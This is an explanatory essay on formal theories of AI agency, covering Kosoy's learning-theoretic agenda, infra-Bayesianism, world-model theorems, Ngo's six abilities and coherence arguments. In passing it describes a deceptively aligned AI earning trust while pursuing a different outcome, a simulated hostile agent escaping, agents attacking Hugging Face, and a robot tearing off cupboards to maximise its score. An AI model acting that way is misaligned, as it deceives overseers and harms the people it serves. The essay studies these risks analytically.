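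One of Kosoy's proposals starts from a set of actions the agent already knows to be safe. Trying these may show that other actions are safe too, and trying those may reveal more. The theory then compares the agent only with the best policy limited to actions the agent could have discovered to be safe. In A1 and A2, no safe action reveals anything about the red button, so the best such policy earns 100 in both worlds, and an agent that never presses red has no regret by this standard. This guarantee is weaker, but people would probably prefer a cautious AI that forgoes the extra 100. Kosoy notes that, with a realistic prior, an agent can only establish approximately that an action is safe.

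### When every hypothesis is false

The learner with two buttons had an easy task because one of its two hypotheses was true. A real agent can't count on this, because it can consider only worlds simple enough for it to work with, and the real world is more complicated, partly because it contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Learning theorists call a problem non-realizable when the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle non-realizable problems, as Kosoy explained on AXRP in 2021.

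An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of a world and leave the rest open. Suppose that pressing the left button earns a point on even rounds, while on odd rounds a rival program, too complicated for the learner to simulate, decides which button earns the point. Every complete description the learner can handle is wrong about the odd rounds. But "left earns a point on even rounds" is true, and it corresponds to the set of all worlds where it holds. The agent evaluates a policy by how well it does in the worst world in that set, as though an opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, chose the world. Someone who knew the rule could guarantee 50 points in 100 rounds. In the long run, an infra-Bayesian agent that learns a class of such partial hypotheses will do about as well as, or better than, the guarantee given by any true hypothesis in the class.

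Ordinary Bayesian methods also work here to some extent. Kosoy cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a predictor whose prior favours simple programs learns to predict the regular part of a sequence correctly, even when no program could produce the whole sequence. That result is about prediction, and she lists the corresponding guarantee for agents that act as an open problem.

Planning for the worst case can reduce an agent's reward. Suppose one option gives half a point every round, and a second gives one point with a probability that may shift between 0.4 and 0.9 in ways the agent can't predict. An agent that plans for the worst case chooses the first option and earns 50 points over 100 rounds. If the probability averages 0.65, the second option would have earned about 65.

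Kosoy also applies the theory to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Whatever is already in the second box, taking both yields $1,000 more, yet agents who take both end up with $1,000 and those who take only the second end up with $1 million. Kosoy told Petillo that she sees this as a case of non-realizability, because the predictor simulates the agent and so the agent can't simulate the predictor. By her account, infra-Bayesian agents act optimally in such problems, which here means taking only the second box.

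### Too many states and too many passwords

A learner also has limited computing time. Efficient learning algorithms exist for environments with a small number of states and no traps, but a room with 100 objects that can each be in ten states has 10¹⁰⁰ states. An agent can handle such a room only by exploiting its structure, for example by treating distant objects as independent. Kosoy is looking for a prior that favours simple worlds, is rich enough to describe ours, and still allows an agent to find good policies in a reasonable time. She thinks deep learning may already use something like such a prior, without anyone understanding how. She gives studying deep learning a lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable.

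Some environments are slow to learn even though they are simple and have no traps. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only when the agent enters the right 20-digit string of zeros and ones, and lets it try again after each mistake. The agent lacks only 20 bits of information, but there are 1,048,576 possible strings, so it will need about half a million attempts on average. No learning algorithm can therefore guarantee that regret grows only in modest proportion to the information the agent lacks. Kosoy suggests treating a password as random noise and judging the agent only on the part of the environment that has some structure to learn.

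She has another idea that bears on both traps and computation. A "metacognitive" agent can choose programs to run and observe their outputs, as well as act on the outside world. Most programs do no lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computation by trial and error, then use what it learned to plan its actions in the outside world more carefully. This helps with the difficulty of the calculation, but it can't reveal what the red button does. The agenda also mentions the danger that an agent certain that running a program never has side effects might simulate a hostile agent, which could then escape.

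### Scoring a policy by how hard it is to match

Regret describes how well a policy learns when its reward is already known. To ask whether an unfamiliar system is an agent at all, one needs a measure that doesn't assume a particular goal. Any policy is optimal for some utility function, if only for one that rewards doing exactly what the policy does. Kosoy's measure penalises such contrived explanations. The goal-directed intelligence of a policy π is

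g(π) = max over ζ and U of [ min K(π′) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) − K(U) ]

Here ζ is a prior and U a utility function that someone might attribute to the system. The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility under ζ and U is at least that of π, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple worlds. The score is high if a simple goal and a reasonable prior explain behaviour that no simple policy could match.

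Suppose the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 300 bits to describe, the utility function takes 50 bits, and the prior departs from the standard one by 20 bits. Subtracting 50 and 20 from 300 shows that π scores at least 230. If the utility function instead rewards only what π does, it takes about 300 bits to describe because it has to contain π, and the result is about zero or less. A rock can't score much either, since a very short program describes everything it does.

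This measure avoids some weaknesses of Legg and Hutter's. A different reference machine changes the score by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a score in the thousands. A version of AIXI that minimises reward ranks last on Legg and Hutter's scale, but on this one it has the same infinite score as AIXI, because "minimise reward" is also a simple goal.

However, the penalty for the prior in this version seems too small. In one possible world, a terminal requires a random million-digit binary password. A prior that gives this world 1,023/1,024 of the probability, and spreads the rest according to ζ₀, incurs a penalty of at most 10 bits. A program that stores the password and types it would score nearly a million without having learned anything. The later version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* fixes this by basing the penalty on a full description of both the utility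 function and the machine that defines the prior. That description would have to include the password.

A reader of the agenda raised a different objection, which also applies to the later version. A program that searches by brute force for the best way to achieve a goal would be a formidable agent, but it would get a low score because it can be very short. It needs little more than a statement of the goal and an instruction to search for an enormously long time. Kosoy agrees, and regards the version without limits on computation as a toy model. Her more realistic measure also counts computing time and memory. It uses the logarithm of time, so a search through 2⁴⁰ options counts about as much as storing 40 bits of the answer.

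She hopes that a high score would also determine what a system wants, because an aligned AI could then infer people's goals from their behaviour. Her first precise conjecture of this kind was false. A reader pointed out that changing how much a Go player values some strange position that never comes up doesn't change its best strategy. Other versions may be true, but nobody can calculate the unlimited score for a real system.

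### The agenda in 2025 and 2026

Work on the programme continues on a small scale. In April 2025 Kosoy announced "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", which went further than a goal the 2023 agenda had set for measuring how hard a class of environments is to learn. In June she announced "Ambiguous Online Learning", in which a learner can give several predictions at once. In January 2026 she invited applications for a mentorship through PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships.

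Kosoy's group, CORAL, consisted of her and Appel when it asked for money to hire a third person. According to Kosoy, in the undated *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, the group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, and the request received no funding. The document lists the group's current topics as how learners exploit structure in the world, metacognitive agents, and situations with several agents.

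No one has yet proved the central theorem. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem finding an algorithm whose regret per round vanishes even when there are traps and the true environment lies outside the learner's hypotheses. It reports no known prior work on this problem. The red button example shows that such a result is impossible under the ordinary definition of regret, so part of the task is to find a better benchmark.

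Readers disagree about how much the agenda could contribute. One commenter thinks that it and other safety research based on AIXI are underrated, and suggests that if alignment research is automated, AI researchers could work on the problems Kosoy has set out. Another thinks that safety research based on AIXI is overrated compared with plans that rely on such automation. Both could be right, since automation would help most with problems that someone has already stated precisely.

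### Learning without a final answer

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), who also want a theory of agents, think this picture of learning is too narrow. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that their field treats learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which the agent can stop. For example, a Go program plays a vast number of games until it plays well, and then its developers stop training it. Abel et al. would rather study learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach an optimal policy. They ask whether regret still applies to such an agent, and leave the question open.

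Suppose the paying button in the two-button room changes sides before each round with a probability of 0.1. A learner that settles on one button after the first press will earn about 50 in 100 rounds. One that always presses whichever button paid last will earn about 90, but it can never stop tracking which button pays. This second learner's regret is about 10 in every 100 rounds, and never shrinks, when compared with someone who knew every change in advance, but it is almost zero when compared with the best policy for someone who knew only the probability of a change. Regret can therefore be used to assess an agent that never stops adapting, if the benchmark policy also keeps adapting. The right benchmark is much less clear when the world keeps changing in ways that no fixed probabilities describe, or when the agent is too limited ever to find the best policy.

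Abel and colleagues also support Kosoy in wanting a standard mathematical model of an agent. They observe that reinforcement learning researchers can easily name one for an environment but have none for an agent. They are more doubtful than she is about representing every goal as a quantity to maximise. This requires a definite ranking of any two experiences, and someone may have no ranking of a walk on the beach against breakfast. Kosoy replies to such objections that expected utility has supported a large body of successful theory, and that critics should offer something better or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. Abel and colleagues mention constraints and logical goals as possible alternatives, but don't yet offer a theory of learning built on them.

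## Using knowledge of the world to reach goals

Two household robots navigate the same building with the same floor plan. One drew the plan by exploring, while the other came from the factory with it installed. Kosoy's definition of an agent requires learning, so the first robot fits it better. But someone who wants to stop the robots has about equal reason to worry about both. This suggests another foundational concept, based on whether a system uses knowledge of its environment to pursue a goal, however it got that knowledge.

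Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the term "agentic planning" for a system's use of models of the world to work out how to reach its objectives and its carrying out of the resulting plans. Carlsmith worries about systems that do this and also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion, and that model fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. He regards agentic planning as much the same thing as agency, and warns that unclear abstractions in this area are among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

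*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. In this section, the term means information inside a system that the system can use to predict what its actions would lead to. A video generator that has no input for actions doesn't qualify.

### One map and ninety routes

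Suppose a delivery robot serves ten places on a ring road, with one stretch of road between each place and the next. It may have to go from any place to any other, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 journeys. One version of the robot stores the shortest route for each journey. Another stores a map of the ten stretches and works out each route when it needs it. If a fallen tree blocks one stretch, 25 of the 90 stored routes fail. The robot with the map deletes that stretch and can still make every journey by going the other way round.

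Engineers could store a detour for every route that a blockage would break, but this would take 250 more entries. With 100 places, the basic list alone would contain 9,900 routes, while the map would have only 100 stretches. The map can also be used for goals that nobody listed in advance, such as visiting four places in the quickest order.

The robot with the map still has to find out about the tree, so it needs to learn a little. In a changing world, Kosoy's concept and this one will usually cover the same systems. They differ on systems that start with all the knowledge they need. For example, the present concept clearly includes a hacking program that has complete documentation of a network and could plan and carry out an attack without discovering anything new.

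The concept also rightly excludes bacteria, a ball in a valley and an expanding vacuum bubble, because they have no world model. It excludes the worm with forty stored ways of breaking into machines too, because the knowledge behind the worm belongs to its makers. A guided missile that tracks its target and steers by formula does have a world model, so the concept covers some systems that don't search internally.

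A system that has a goal and some knowledge uses that knowledge to reach the goal only if the knowledge guides what it does. Philosophers of action have struggled to state this condition exactly. Suppose someone plans to drop a glass at a party to distract the guests, and the thought makes them so nervous that the glass slips. Their desire to distract the guests and their belief that dropping the glass would do so caused it to fall, but they weren't carrying out the plan. Engineers can at least test whether a robot's map guides its movements by editing the map. If they delete a clear stretch of the shortest route, a robot that uses its map will take a longer one.

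### Ngo's six abilities

A satellite navigator has a map and a destination, yet hardly anyone fears it. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) offers a way to distinguish it from more worrying systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do intellectually. Ngo treats agency as a combination of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

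- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
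- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. Navigation software is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around heavy traffic, and it may have slight traces of the others. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Humans lack coherence when they feel conflicted, and they aren't fully consequentialist because they often follow moral rules. A very advanced physics model might understand almost everything about the world except that its own outputs are part of it.

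Ngo drew up the list because he was dissatisfied with the alternatives. Expected utility is too broad, since practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires an explicitly represented objective, but it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Their definition also puts gradient descent in the same class as a person planning a career. Ngo's list separates the two, because gradient descent has no self-awareness and doesn't consider long plans.

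Ngo also distinguishes an agent's own goals from its design objectives, meaning whatever its designers or evolution selected it to do well at. Insects contribute to complex societies without understanding what their instincts achieve. Similarly, a program could do very well on the stock market and gain a great deal of economic power without understanding its effect on society. Ngo mostly sets such cases aside, but safety teams have to deal with them, and a theory that starts from the use of world knowledge offers little help.

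Ngo presents the list as a starting point, not a complete definition, and gives no rule for combining the six scores. The machine that plans once and then acts with its sensors off would score high on planning and near zero on flexibility, and we can't tell from the list whether it is more of an agent than a cat. Nobody has proved theorems about combining the scores. But testers can check some abilities separately, for instance by blocking a road to test flexibility.

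A high score on all six wouldn't establish that a system is dangerous. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI might never seek influence if its goal were to stay subordinate to humans. Power also helps only with goals that are large enough in scale. Training tasks are small, but he expects goals to generalise along with the concepts an agent uses to describe them. An agent that always earned reward by collecting resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere.

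He argued in 2020 that even an intelligent system will lack these abilities unless training selects for them. The human visual system does sophisticated work without being goal-directed itself, and a question-answering AI might be similar. He also gave two main reasons to expect agency anyway. Agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions do better in open-ended environments, and companies will want AI that can work out how to do a broad task by itself. The second prediction has held up well, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 illustrate.

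### Causal knowledge from robust decisions

A system can have a world model even if its developers didn't build one in. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind give conditions under which a competent system must have acquired knowledge of its environment, whatever its architecture and training.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that cope with changes in how their environment works. Its example is a doctor who moves to a new ward. Suppose the doctor's job is to sort patients into infected and healthy, with one point for each correct answer. Infection causes fever, so a doctor who has merely noticed that feverish patients are usually infected will do well. On the new ward, everyone has taken a drug that lowers fever but has no effect on infection. A doctor who relies on the correlation will now declare too many patients healthy, while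 one who knows what causes what will ignore temperature.

This makes it plausible that causal knowledge helps. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent can't do without it if it is to cope with every change of a certain kind. They show how to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose the doctor can't examine anyone, and knows only that a treatment has cured a random share q of the infected patients. If a share p had the infection before, the share that still has it is (1 − q)p. The best answer for every patient is "infected" while this is above one half, and "healthy" once it is below. If the doctor switches answers at q = 0.375, then

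(1 − 0.375) · p = 0.5

and p must be 0.8. The doctor never stated this probability, but no other value would make switching at that point correct. By combining different changes and finding the mixtures at which the decision switches, researchers can recover both the probabilities and the graph of which variables affect which. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains why this reaches so far back. The agent has to know how the direct causes of its reward work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

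If the agent's policies are optimal, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the outcome but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes. They measured how the reconstruction's accuracy depends on the shortfall in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

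The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of those changes, without retraining. No actual doctor does this, though Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have part of the causal knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment its reward depends on, so it covers sorting patients but not treating them. Richens and Everitt thought they could drop this assumption, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequences of decisions in which actions do have such effects.

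### A predictive model from long goals

The second theorem covers agents that act on their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

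The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities must stay constant, and some series of actions must lead from each state to every other. This last condition rules out traps like Kosoy's red button. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and doesn't act at random. Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who sees only how the agent responds to various goals can then calculate an estimate p̂ with

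|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method resembles the one with the doctor. Suppose a kitchen door sticks, and each pull opens it with probability 0.7. A researcher has the robot press a green or red button and then pull the door ten times. Green succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and red succeeds if it opens more than k times. The robot's only useful decision is which button to press. When k is 6, green succeeds with probability 0.35 and red with 0.65, so a perfect robot presses red. When k is 7, green succeeds with probability 0.62, so the robot presses green. Dividing the switching point by the number of pulls gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. This is only approximate, because a door that opened 72% of the time would have produced the same switch.

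A robot with δ = 0.5 needs only half the best possible chance of success. It might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, for which the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.2. If the robot met the same standard on goals of depth 2,001, the error would be at most about 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it achieves a reasonable fraction of the best possible chance of success on very long goals.

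The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a machine blows a fuse once in 1,000 uses, the formula allows an error of 0.003 for a perfect agent at depth 201, which is three times the fault's probability. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent distinguishes this fault from one that never happens. A safety team using the recovered model to check for rare accidents would need much deeper goals.

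Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent could handle longer goals when it was given more experience. It still failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent managed longer goals. However, this agent already had an explicit world model, learned from experience. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

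A second result in the paper exempts short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. To open the door in one step, a robot needs to know only that pulling is more likely to work than pushing. The chances might be 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.07 and 0.02, and the best action would be the same. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent don't narrow the range of possible values for any of the probabilities. This is relevant to proposals to make AI safer by training it to care only about immediate results. Such a system wouldn't need a world model, but it could still have one.

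*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two buttons, which always gives at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, so the agent can be less general than the original theorem required.

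His result also holds when the agent can't see the full state. Oddly, even if every state looks the same to it, an optimal agent must still know the probabilities. A robot that can't see whether the door opened still has to press the right button at the start. Cifuentes explains that after the first step the robot can satisfy these goals by moving about at random, since there is no time limit. It only has to work out which of the two goals is more likely to come true that way. If the goals referred only to what the robot can observe, and everything looked the same, an optimal robot would need no such knowledge. The theorem's strength therefore depends partly on allowing goals about things the agent can't see.

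### What a recoverable model leaves open

Anyone who reads the 90 stored routes can draw the map of the ring road, because the routes between neighbouring places are the ten stretches. The list contains a map in the same sense that, according to the 2025 theorem, agents contain world models. But the robot with the list still can't get around the tree. A gigantic table with the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proposal to start from the use of knowledge was meant to separate the map from the list, and these theorems don't do that. Better evidence that a system uses its knowledge comes from altering its internal plan and seeing its behaviour change to match, as researchers did with the Sokoban networks.

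The theorems also don't show that a system has goals of its own. In the 2025 theorem, an agent is a rule that accepts any goal someone gives it, which leaves open what the system would pursue if no one gave it a goal. A system that strongly preferred its own goal might ignore the ones in the test and so fail the competence requirement. The theorem then wouldn't apply to it, even if it planned with an excellent world model.

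Success at a single goal is not evidence of a world model. *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* is about whether systems that steer the world must contain a model and a search. In a discussion of it, one reader offers a black hole as a counterexample, because it pulls distant matter into a small region without modelling anything. The 2025 theorem avoids this counterexample by requiring success at many different goals, which a black hole can't achieve. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller of a system responds to each state in a fixed way, and the response could be the same in every state. People often cite the theorem as proof that every such controller must be a model of the system.

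The theorems could still be useful for safety. Several proposals depend on an accurate model that people can use to check an AI's plans, and the 2025 result suggests that people could extract one from the AI itself. But this would take many questions. Even the small test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, each of which needs its own series of goals, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge the need for methods that scale better.

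### Trusting a system to get there

If the theorems take goals as given, we need a separate account of what it means for a system to have one. Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) approaches this through trust. An observer may be confident that a system will reach some outcome even if they can't predict the steps it will take.

Suppose a visitor takes a taxi to the station in an unfamiliar city. The route passes twelve junctions with three exits each, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible series of turns. The visitor has no idea which one the driver will take, but might still be 95% sure of arriving. This confidence makes sense only if the driver knows the roads and uses that knowledge to get to the station. By contrast, someone who can predict where a ball rolling into a valley will stop can usually predict its path too.

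This kind of trust links knowledge and goals without requiring anyone to find a utility function inside the driver. But it depends on the observer. Another taxi driver could predict every turn, and that wouldn't make the first driver less capable. The observer also has to know which outcome to expect. A deceptively aligned AI would earn people's trust for the outcome they want while using its knowledge to reach a different one. Trust of this kind describes well how people rely on capable systems, but it is less useful for finding out what an unfamiliar system is aiming at.

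### Goals as models of the world

Another approach is to treat a goal as the same kind of thing as a belief, as active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does for living things. An organism has a model that predicts what it will observe, and it tries to keep its surprise low. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a robot expects a cup on the table with a probability of 0.9, its surprise is 0.15 bits if it finds the cup there and 3.3 bits if it finds the table empty.

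*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes two ways to reduce surprise. The robot can change its model and accept that the cup is gone, or it can change the world by putting a cup on the table. An expectation that the robot always revises to fit the evidence is an ordinary belief, while one that it keeps and acts to fulfil works as a goal. The theory therefore has to specify which expectations the robot will revise, since a robot that could revise all of them would soon accept an empty table. Kapelko defines agency as a balance between curiosity and the drive to keep many reliable options open, but admits that this definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

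Richens and colleagues say that their theorem supports theories of this type because it derives world models from competence instead of assuming them. The theorem supports only the theories' claim about world models, since an agent could meet its conditions with a goal that looks nothing like a prediction.

Ngo adapts the idea in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026). A goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions global but shallow, because they can score almost any possible world but usually do so by a few simple features. He calls goal-models local but deep. For example, someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how many points a slightly different cathedral would lose.

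A goal-model might help the kitchen robot. The robot's utility function counted the delivered cup and the doors opened, so tearing the cupboards off the wall got the highest score. A model of the kitchen as its owner wants it would include cupboards on the wall, so tearing them off would be a large departure from the model. This helps only if the model is accurate about what the owner cares about, and making it accurate is a version of the original problem. Still, people may find it easier to show a robot a good kitchen than to list everything that could be wrong with one.

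Goal-models do worse when an agent has to compromise. Suppose one way of fetching the cup will certainly scratch a cupboard, and another has a 10% chance of breaking the cup. A utility function settles the choice once someone assigns numbers to a scratch and a broken cup. A goal-model includes neither outcome, but the robot still has to choose. Ngo suggests that it is often a mistake to ask for such comparisons, since great artists are great partly because they refuse to compromise. That may be true of artists, but a household robot will have to choose between imperfect results every day.

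Ngo accepts that goal-models work best close to the goal. The head of a company can keep it on a steady upward path through continual adjustments, which is control in Demski's sense. A student who wants to run a company one day has to compare plans first, which looks more like selection. Ngo proposes that people make even these choices by control, because they keep adjusting their lives to fit an identity such as "I'm a good person". A reader asked where identities come from and why some are preferable to others. A reply in the same discussion was that new identities fit earlier ones and that the process ultimately depends on what the brain has rewarded, which would mean that the theory still relies on something like a score.

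Another reader of the essay tested the idea on a working example, the decision transformer. This is a network that learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as people playing video games. To make it act, one tells it that the player eventually wins and has it predict the player's next move. It has no utility function, and it plays reasonably well at little cost. But it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose 1% of recorded players make a brilliant move that wins 90% of the time, and the other 99% make an ordinary move that wins 30% of the time. Among the winners, the share who made the brilliant move is

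0.009 / (0.009 + 0.297) ≈ 0.03

so the network makes the ordinary move about 97% of the time. It has predicted how winners usually play, which is different from working out how to win. The network can also mistake correlation for causation, like the doctor on the new ward, and its choices depend on an implicit guess about how it will act later. According to the reader, fully correcting that last fault amounts to searching through the tree of possible futures, which can be expensive.

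A more favourable comment compares a goal-model to a program's source code and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. The source code is more useful when something unexpected happens. For example, a robot whose goal refers to "the kitchen" might move to a home where people cook, eat and sleep in one room. A table of scores for arrangements of the old kitchen would not cover this room, but a model of how the parts of a kitchen serve the people who use it could help the robot decide what to keep tidy.

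Ngo describes the idea as inchoate and says that he doesn't know what a world model is. He is dissatisfied with defining one by the observations it predicts, which he compares to defining a parliament by the laws it produces. He suspects that a world model consists of many partial models that sometimes disagree, and that the important question is how they reach enough agreement to make one prediction. A goal-model would presumably have the same structure, so a safety team checking a system's goal might find several, with no settled rule for which one prevails.

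## Agency as the description that best predicts behaviour

Nobody has yet defined a goal-model precisely, but a utility function has a precise definition and is supported by a well-known family of arguments, called coherence arguments. These are meant to show that any system that doesn't defeat its own purposes must behave as though it were maximising expected utility, whatever its internal workings. If they also showed that such a system has goals, researchers wouldn't need to look for goals in a very capable AI to conclude that it would have them.

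### Paying to go in a circle

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) starts with an example about pizza. Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They have a mushroom slice and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then swap for onion and then for mushroom, both for free, and end up with the slice they started with and a penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* is about such cases.

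The same reasoning applies to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No single exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and later accepted only two or three apples for one. If Alice wants more fruit and never wastes any in this way, an observer can describe her as giving each fruit a consistent value, even if she has no such numbers in her head.

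These arguments support some conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem better than others. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem doesn't mention exploitation, so each condition needs a separate money-pump argument. The condition that a system can compare any two options is hard to defend this way. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, and a €100 bonus on either doesn't settle it. They might swap Paris with the bonus for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the bonus, and so lose €100. But they can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up, even though no utility function represents their preferences.

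### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, makes the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example is a robot that only twitches. If it twitches left or right ten times, there are 1,024 possible sequences. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence it actually produces and 0 to the other 1,023. Similarly, the pizza buyer perfectly maximises a utility function that ranks that exact series of swaps above every alternative.

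So the coherence arguments constrain a system only if we already assume that it cares about certain kinds of results, such as money or fruit. In a fully predictable world, the conditions about lotteries would hardly matter, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be strange if having such a ranking were enough to imply that advanced AI is dangerous.

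One reply adds a premise about training. Reinforcement learning usually scores results, so an agent that kept using up resources only to end up where it started would lose reward, and training would tend to remove the habit. This is plausible, but the conclusion then depends on how developers train AI as well as on coherence. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by Katja Grace, argues that the concern requires goal-directed behaviour only to become more likely, not to be logically implied. Advanced systems would tend to become more coherent until further improvement wasn't worth the effort, which would raise that likelihood. Shah's point about logic and Grace's claim about the tendency can both be correct.

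In another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards whatever that object in fact causes. He argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as maximising expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way is a bad idea, because you would have to know all ten twitches before you could write down the utility function, so it couldn't help you predict any of them. By contrast, "it wants to reach its charger" is a short description that predicts a robot's turns in buildings you have never seen it enter.

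### Three ways to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already based a theory of mind on this kind of usefulness. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance uses what the thing is built to do, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing how it works. The intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

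Three of his cases differ in how much the intentional stance helps. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still need physics to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a computer that plays a game well, the intentional stance is clearly better. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play at a high level without a tree search. A mechanical description of that network would mostly be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. The intentional stance therefore counts the network as an agent, though a definition that requires internal search might exclude it.

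### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. An observer considers two families of hypotheses about a system. A device hypothesis states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An agent hypothesis states a goal, and the observer works out what a roughly rational system with that goal would do. If the observer initially considers the two families equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

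P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent hypotheses and D is its average probability under the device hypotheses, with each average weighted by the observer's prior.

Suppose a robot turns left or right ten times, and nine of the turns bring it closer to its charger. If the robot is an agent that turns toward the charger 90% of the time, the probability of this sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If it is a device that turns at random, the probability is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If these were the only two hypotheses and were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is an agent would be about 0.975. But suppose the nine turns toward the charger were all left turns and the tenth was a right turn. A device that turns left 90% of the time would explain the sequence equally well, and the observer couldn't distinguish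 it from the agent until the robot started from somewhere else.

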